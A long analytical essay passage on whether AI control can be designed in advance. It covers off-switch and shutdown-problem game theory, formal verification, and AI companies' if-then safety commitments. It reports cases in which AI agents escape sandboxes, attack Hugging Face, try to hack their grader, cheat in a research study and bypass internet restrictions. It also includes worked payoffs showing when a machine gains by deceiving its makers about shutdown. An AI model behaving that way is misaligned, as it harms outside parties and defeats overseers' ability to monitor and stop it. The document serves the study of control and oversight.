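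The American pause on advanced AI has a clearer end and someone to declare it, but the condition for ending it is weak. The department only has to write rules, which it could do on schedule before anyone knows how to control the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, wrote in November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

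The NIH guidelines avoided both weaknesses by lifting the moratorium for one kind of experiment at a time. A biologist who wanted to work with mouse DNA knew what kind of laboratory and bacterium the guidelines required, and didn't have to wait for agreement about the whole field. The British committee of MPs has proposed a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and testing, which could make similar decisions for AI. But the regulator would need to know what to measure, and the committee lists the lack of any definition of unacceptable harm among the gaps in British safeguards.

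## Whether a control for AI can be designed before the AI exists

A pause in AI development gives researchers time to work on controls, but the time is useful only if they can design controls for systems nobody has built. Amodei doubts that researchers could have made much progress on controls with models as weak as those of 2023. Others think it is too late to start work on controls once a dangerous model exists. Some of them have tried to design controls in advance, mostly with mathematics.

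### The case for solving control first

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A fast machine may finish an irreversible action before people have enough information to intervene. Because they can't rely on correcting the machine, they need to be sure before starting it that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the games define victory wrongly, the machine might win by that definition while ruining the country it was defending.

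Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions. This doesn't really answer Wiener, because a machine needs no will to follow a badly written instruction too quickly for anyone to stop it. But Wiener's argument covers only machines that act both fast and irrevocably, which excludes an ordinary thermostat, since people can set it wrongly and correct it later.

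In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect a deadline for solving control. He imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. People would need control of the first machine, because they might have little influence over the later ones. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is a slightly odd argument for solving control first, because the machine would supply part of the solution and people would still need a reason to trust its advice.

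In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom explained why that trust might be misplaced. Suppose an AI has goals that its makers would want to change. While it is weak, it has a reason to behave well, because otherwise they will correct it or switch it off. Once it can resist them, that reason disappears and it may stop behaving well. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour could come from a safe AI or from a dangerous one that is still weak. The argument assumes that the AI has lasting goals and can predict how its makers will react, which may not be true of every AI.

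The computer scientist Stuart Russell, author of *Human Compatible* (2019), compares AI with nuclear fusion. Physicists learned to release enormous amounts of fusion energy when they built the hydrogen bomb. Fusion research since then has largely meant learning to contain the reaction, and nobody in the field regards containment as a separate subject for ethicists. Russell thinks control should be just as integral to AI research. The comparison supports treating control as ordinary engineering work, but it gives less support to the idea that control can come first, because physicists have spent decades learning about containment from experimental reactors. Those experiments could be done safely because hot fuel cools when it touches the reactor wall, which stops the reaction.

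Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most demanding version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say researchers can test and correct an AI only while it is too weak to defeat them, so a control method must work the first time researchers use it on an AI that could. If it failed, nobody would be left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't reach to repair. Engineers still lose some probes, even though they understand probes far better than anyone understands AI.

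A common objection is that there may be no single first time. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will make clumsy attempts to escape control, and people will survive these and learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people would learn little from a clumsy attempt about what a much more capable system would try. As with Wildavsky's trial and error, the disagreement depends on how closely small failures resemble large ones.

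### The off-switch game

An off switch is the obvious control for a misbehaving machine, but a machine with a goal has a reason to disable it because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would do better by not disabling the switch.

Their game has one robot, one human and one action the robot could take. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

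Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the human knows what the action is worth and never errs, the human allows it when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 60% of 10, or 6, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone rather than acting immediately.

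Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for the decision of a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. This gain is the quasi-option value of waiting, because the human's decision gives the robot information.

The result changes if the human makes mistakes or the robot is more confident. The human's error rate in the table is the share of cases in which they make the wrong choice, and it is the same for good and bad actions.

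| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 5% of the time | Wait, human errs 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 5 |

With these payoffs, the robot gains by waiting only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. A robot that is 60% sure gains by waiting for a human who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at 99% the human must be wrong less than 1% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses by waiting for one who makes any errors.

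People sometimes want a machine to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler trying to switch off the self-driving car taking them to nursery. But a machine that is confident and wrong about what people want will be hard to correct, and a more capable machine will usually be more confident. Designers can't solve this by making every machine extremely uncertain, because a machine with no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from.

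*The Off-Switch Game* assumed that people are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and this assumption is harder to relax. An advanced AI might know a great deal that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

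| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell whether it has old or new code. On the old system the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On the new system it is worth +2, so the human agrees. The average over both systems is 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The human still refuses on the old system and agrees on the new one, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. An assistant that has no goal except to help therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time.

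The problem would be solved if the human and the assistant told each other everything, but Garber and colleagues show that partial remedies can make it worse. Giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less often.

The off-switch game is useful because it identifies what a deferential machine would have to believe, but it doesn't show how to give a machine those beliefs. Developers train language models on text and rewards, and nobody knows how to check that such a model is uncertain about human wishes in the way the theorem requires.

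### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had earlier studied a machine with a fixed goal. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, which is close to what Collingridge meant when he applied the word to decisions. They also stated a control-first requirement, because they thought a failure to make an AI corrigible was reason enough to give up on the project. For a machine with a shutdown button, they set five conditions:

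1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does nothing to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It does nothing to make them press it.
4. It builds other systems only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it does its job.

A natural design is to reward the machine for its work if nobody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the reward for its work is 100, and there is a 50% chance that its makers will press the button. The machine can deceive them to lower that chance to 10%, or alarm them to raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces the reward for its work to 90. Its best choice depends on the reward for shutting down.

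| Reward for shutting down | Leave the makers alone | Deceive them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 83 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 |

If the reward for having the button pressed is too low, the machine gains by deceiving its makers, and if it is too high, the machine gains by frightening them into pressing it, perhaps by doing something harmful. When the rewards for pressing and not pressing are equal, the machine is indifferent to which they choose and has no reason to manipulate them.

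Indifference is only a partial solution. Designers would have to keep the two rewards matched as circumstances changed, and an indifferent machine has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known design met all five conditions.

Soares and colleagues also rejected two simpler ideas. The first was to penalise deception, which would give the machine a reason to look for tricks that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerator to it. The second was to make the machine uncertain about its goal, an idea that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later developed. Soares and colleagues imagined a machine that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people,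 because it is certain about the instruction itself. The off-switch game avoids this only if the machine is uncertain about what people want, including whether its designers described it correctly.

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems showing that the difficulty is fairly general. As *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, summarises them, agents that meet a few modest-looking conditions will often try to get their shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Some of the qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to tell better options from worse, can strengthen this incentive.

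Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it shows much about catastrophes. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the shutdown button to get them. Thorstad's dog would prefer to eat the disgusting thing it has found in the street, but drops it when he asks. An AI might similarly prefer to continue its work unless someone tells it to stop.

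Thorstad also questions the informal argument that an AI with almost any goal will want to survive. An AI may have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that outweigh its reasons to keep running. In the cases that matter most, continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, which would defeat many of the goals an AI might have. Some current models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but those experiments involved no catastrophe, and clearer instructions removed much of the resistance. These are reasonable objections to treating resistance as inevitable, but they don't provide a control, because a developer would still need evidence that a particular model had the right goals.

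Some researchers would use an AI's desire for shutdown as a safety device. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the final goal of being shut down, and argues that designers can stop it from manipulating people into shutting it down. In a 2026 proposal by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, a system too weak to reach the shutdown goal does useful work as its second-best goal, while one strong enough to break out of its containment shuts itself down. *The Law of Stop* points out that this protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems, which engineers can't guarantee.

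*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects the two lines of research by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person. It adds the option of deferring to the person, which the standard shutdown problem leaves out. Each of these designs gives up some performance to make shutdown safer, and Thorstad thinks the loss is large enough that people should first establish how serious the resistance to shutdown is.

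### Proving that a system is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want developers to prove that an AI is safe before using it for dangerous work. They argue that testing can't provide this assurance because testers may miss a serious fault. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The approach has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Other people can check this result.

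Suppose an AI runs the valves in a chemical plant. The world model describes how each valve changes the pressure in the tanks, and the specification is that the pressure must stay below the limit. The verifier proves that no sequence of commands the AI can give will push the pressure above the limit. But if the world model leaves out corrosion, a tank can burst below the limit even though the proof is correct, just as many boilers burst at normal pressure.

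The main objection to formal verification is that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach therefore only moves the problem, and he would rather spend the effort working out what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is extremely sceptical that proofs will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats, and says that engineers have understood the practical limits of such proofs for decades.

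*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the original proposal's co-authors, replies to both critics. The proposal also has a partial answer, which is to use a world model that exaggerates the possible harm where it can't be exact. The physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere did the same, but they had to exaggerate one reaction rate, while a model for a general-purpose AI would have to cover people, markets and computer networks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but describes some of them as still challenging to construct.

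Some critics go further and claim such a proof is impossible. They argue that a superintelligence could run any program, and computer scientists have shown that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, replies that the lack of a general method doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers regularly prove things about much more complicated software. The result doesn't stop designers from building an AI whose safety they can prove, but it doesn't help them prove anything about a trained model.

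Dalrymple and his co-authors support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But the same history also shows that people built bridges before they had that theory.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on provably safe AI, directed by Dalrymple. The programme had planned to invest in specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier AI improved so quickly that the programme had to change course, and it now concentrates on the tools themselves. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, fleets of AI agents will use these tools to produce work that comes with a proof. The basic idea stayed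 the same, but the plan relied on guesses about future AI and had to be revised within a few years.

### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Another way to make control easier is to build a different kind of AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) blame much of the danger on agency, an AI's ability to plan and act in pursuit of goals. They appeal to the precautionary principle because the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world and only tries to explain what it observes.

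One component of the design generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the evidence, the answer should reflect the disagreement between them. A prediction can influence what it predicts, as an election forecast may change how people vote. To avoid this, users can ask what would happen if the AI didn't exist.

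Bengio and colleagues expect this AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training has one correct solution and more computing power brings it closer to that solution. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. Their expectation is plausible in theory, but nobody can confirm it without building large versions of the system.

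The Scientist AI could help researchers, or it could act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. The limit is hard to choose because small risks add up. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that takes a million actions just under this limit has about a 63% chance of causing one, if the risks are independent. The limit would therefore have to depend on how many actions the agent takes, and the guardrail would have to estimate very small probabilities accurately.

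A second objection is that people can turn an AI that answers questions into one that acts. A user could ask which action is most likely to make money, carry it out automatically, and ask again. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that companies would do this because agents are more useful than systems that only advise. The proposal by Bengio and colleagues gives developers a safer option but doesn't require them to use it. They accept that others may build agents anyway, so they also designed the guardrail.

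### Learning from models that exist

Opponents of solving control first can point out that much of the early theory concerned machines unlike today's. Soares and colleagues imagined programmers who write down a goal for the machine to maximise. Developers of language models don't write down such a goal, and they can't look up what goals, if any, training produces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most widely used way to align these models, came from experiments on working systems.

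A study from August 2026 shows that such experiments can be productive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), making things up, and obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a document.

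Teams of five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

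The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

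The models are small, and two of the three authors work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, so independent replication would be valuable. Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods they proposed, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Even so, the study is good evidence that researchers can reduce a fault quickly once they have a model that shows it and a test that measures it.

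Work on existing models can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Someone working from the theory of 2015 would probably not have prepared for instructions hidden in a web page, which became a problem once developers gave language models tools. But the list of ten also includes deception, power-seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured). Theorists had described versions of these long before anyone could measure them in a language model. Their theories helped people decide what to test for but didn't provide the fixes.

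Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that anyone could finish designing the controls beforehand. They regard making current AIs follow instructions as a well-defined technical problem. But they think every solution for keeping control of many rapidly changing AIs can create new difficulties, so safeguards have to develop alongside the AI systems.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion, though they are less worried about the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and that people can keep control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They expect dangerous tendencies to show up early, because an AI will have to perform well in unimportant jobs before anyone gives it important ones.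 Since nobody can predict which harms will occur, they put resilience first, as Wildavsky did. Better protection against hacking, for instance, is useful whether the attacker is a person, a person using AI, or an AI alone.

Building resilience is sensible because it doesn't depend on a particular forecast, but it helps only with harm that people survive. Bostrom's treacherous turn also predicts that an AI will behave well in unimportant jobs, so Narayanan and Kapoor need some reason to think that this good behaviour is sincere.

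### Whether tests on weaker models predict stronger ones

The methods in the August study carried over to larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest increase in size tested there was less than fivefold. Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the real problem, in which an existing model helps to align its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

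This shows that a fix for a known fault can carry over to a slightly stronger model. Predicting which new faults a stronger model will have is harder. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Other faults may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, so half-hour experiments would miss them. The study didn't check whether the improvements last after a lot more reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers often make models more capable.

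Models have also become better at recognising tests, as researchers reported repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and this can make passing a test weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model misbehaves in 1% of tests if it can't recognise them. If the model passes 500 tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.07%. But if a dangerous model would recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the chance stays at 10%.

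Real models fall between these cases, because they don't recognise every test and may not behave differently when they do. Researchers can make tests more realistic or read the reasoning that many models write before answering. But findings from the same two years suggest that this reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, since it doesn't always reveal what led to the answer. Both changes make old results less useful for predicting new models, and matter most for the hidden dangers that Bostrom described.

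### The three engineering conditions

Engineers could design controls for the first reactor in advance because they had a tested theory of how it could fail, had time to interrupt a failure, and could predict from safe tests what would happen beyond the danger point. AI only partly meets each of these conditions.

Researchers have a partial theory of how AI fails. They understand why rewarding an imperfect measure of success leads to reward hacking, and they can reproduce it in experiments. The off-switch game and the shutdown problem are exact theories, but they describe idealised agents, and nobody has shown that trained models resemble those agents closely enough for the theorems to apply. The theory of atmospheric ignition was also incomplete, but physicists knew that it overstated the danger. Experts disagree about whether the theory of AI failure does the same, as Thorstad suspects,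 or omits the worst dangers.

The time available to respond depends on the failure. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, which gives developers many chances to stop and test it. A model that gives bad medical advice also does harm slowly enough for people to notice a pattern. But an agent can send a damaging command in less than a second, and many copies can run at once. AI has no natural equivalent of delayed neutrons, but developers can create a delay by making an agent wait for approval. Each wait makes the agent less useful, though, and the person approving its actions has to be able to judge them. *The Law of Stop* compares this to a train, where no rule can shorten the distance the brakes need. Hidden failures are harder still to control, because people can't use the available time if they don't know anything is wrong.

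Safe tests are the hardest of the three to obtain. Developers can safely test weak models, and for known faults the results apply reasonably well to somewhat stronger ones. But AI researchers have no equivalent of Fermi's neutron measurements to show how close a model is to escaping human control. If Bostrom is right, the model's behaviour changes at the point where the tests stop being safe.

Without such tests, an AI developer could try to make the worst failure physically impossible by running a model on computers with no outside connection. This control is easy to design in advance because it depends much less on the model's goals. But people still read an isolated model's answers and act on them, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training will want to connect the model to its customers.

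## What AI companies require before training and release

No AI developer can yet use safe tests to show how close a model is to escaping human control, but the leading companies have kept building models. Several have written rules that take effect when a model shows a particular dangerous ability. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, reached the highest danger level in OpenAI's rules and got around OpenAI's network restrictions. These events provide some evidence of how such rules work in practice.

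### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if a model has a stated dangerous ability, the company will have a stated safeguard in place or hold up the work until it does. It takes five steps:

1. Name a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons.
2. Set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due. This might be giving real help to someone with only basic scientific training.
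3. Test new models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
4. Decide in advance which safeguards are due at that level, such as filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights.
5. Stop if a model reaches the threshold and the safeguards are missing.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds most of these parts in several companies' policies. METR is a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. The policies include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and an intention to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model's capabilities.

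People who disagree about what AI will be able to do can accept the same if-then commitment, because it requires the safeguards only if a model passes the threshold. Someone who thinks AI will never help anyone make a biological weapon and someone who expects it to do so next year can both sign.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, defended early and imperfect versions of it in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. He accepted that companies were making these promises before anyone knew exactly where to set the thresholds or how to test for them. He thought they should start anyway and improve the promises with practice, because AI might become dangerous before experts had worked out proper standards. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

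His argument resembles Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct. But making a promise easy for a company to improve also makes it easy to weaken.

A test can detect an ability only after a model has it, so a company needs to start work on safeguards before its models reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 points on some test, models gain 10 points a month, and the safeguards take four months to build. The company has to start when its models score 60. If models begin to gain 20 points a month, it has to start at 20, when the danger may still look remote. A speedup like this is a practical concern. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI itself was much of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI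 model over safety concerns*.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first well-known policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modeled the policy's numbered levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each level specified how Anthropic had to protect a model from theft and what the company had to show before releasing it. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase in the effective computing power used in training, and would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

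The policy was incomplete, as Karnofsky would have expected. Anthropic had not written the requirements for the fourth level but promised to do so before training a model that reached the third.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced much of this with published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

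That is a large change because the pledge now depends on other companies as well as Anthropic's own safeguards. Amodei wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will rarely have a significant lead, so the conditions for a pause will rarely be met.

Version 3.0 is a much weaker control-first requirement than the earlier version, because publishing regular reports doesn't delay training or release. The best defence of the change is the race objection. A promise that a company would break under pressure is also worth little, and Anthropic may be more honest in Version 3.0 about what it would do. Outsiders can at least learn about the dangers from the reports.

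### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

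Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. For self-improvement, the Critical level means fully automated AI research. One sign would be AI achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

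OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. The framework is therefore stricter than a rule that covers only released products, because it also applies to training and internal use.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. A specification is a document, and it could rank near the bottom of NASA's scale of readiness. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that actually reduce the risk enough during development, which is much more demanding. Someone could cite the first passage to justify continuing training or the second to justify stopping it.

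| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops development | Safeguards fall behind the models | Inadequate safeguards, but only if Anthropic has a significant lead | A model is Critical and OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards |
| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | The pledge stands, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may continue | OpenAI may reduce its safeguards, under conditions |

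OpenAI sets fairly strict conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival's model. It must confirm that the rival has released the model, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Several companies following this rule could still lower their standards one after another, each staying slightly safer than the rival it was responding to.

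OpenAI also judges its own evidence, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

### A test that did the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei says similar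 but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet.

This was far below the framework's definition of severe harm, but it exposed a weakness in the third step of an if-then commitment. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and has the best available tools, because a gentler test could miss a dangerous ability. This also removes the control inside the model, so safety depends on the barriers around it. Fermi could measure his pile while it was still harmless, but an AI company that tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack has to let it try.

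OpenAI had isolated the agents before the attack, but that control failed. It added most of its other controls afterwards. The company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It then brought back a more restricted way to run code and assessed each task before allowing it to resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

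OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had covered only high-risk internal uses and frontier reinforcement learning. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. If they detect something worrying, automated investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

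OpenAI later replayed the July attack with the new monitoring in place. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, because 30 hours is plenty of time to shut the agents down. But a monitor built by engineers who already know what one attack looked like may miss a different one.

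### The first Critical model

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites this and the July attack as the two developments that showed the growing risks. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested on a smaller scale to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

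OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, the first model the company had put at that level. OpenAI began releasing it with extra safeguards two days later, less than four weeks after first saying that it might be Critical.

OpenAI had the extra safeguards in place before it released Astra, but not all of them before the model acquired the ability. It therefore met its requirement for release, assuming that the safeguards work. In August some of Astra's training and tests already met the new security standard, while a significant number of other tasks had to wait for upgrades. This lag was probably inevitable under a rule that depends on tests, because OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical only after training had made it so.

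OpenAI could have left itself more time to update its rules. Its 2025 framework says the company expected to do this before any model became Critical. In August, when Astra may already have been Critical, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The pauses were nevertheless expensive, and they show that a large company will sometimes delay profitable work because a model has come close to a threshold.

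OpenAI treated the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, more strictly. The company had planned an October release, but the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A control-first requirement for release should work this way, since the check came before any customer could use the model. But deciding not to release a model doesn't by itself limit what a company does with it internally.

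### The switch that didn't work

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was looking for obscure information and was supposed to work without internet access. When its searches failed, it began probing its restrictions and found a way past them. It reached an outside chatbot, asked it a simple question about France, and then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI's report on the incident.

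Of the two assumptions, only the second was true. Business Today reports, from OpenAI's account, that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a member of staff began looking at the alert three minutes later. But an automatic mechanism that should have stopped the run did not work. NDTV Profit writes that staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. Israel National News' *OpenAI halts training after AI model bypasses restrictions* relays a Fortune report that also describes both the failure and the manual stop.

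The standard OpenAI announced in August required staff to pause the run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false, but they took five times as long. The harm was trivial this time, but an agent like the ones in July could have done a great deal of damage in the same period.

OpenAI had the automatic stop before the event that showed the need for it, so it would have met a rule that only required having one. As with the shutdown system at Chernobyl, a useful rule would have required proof that the stop worked in the conditions where people would need it. OpenAI could have checked this with little effort by regularly triggering the stop on a harmless run.

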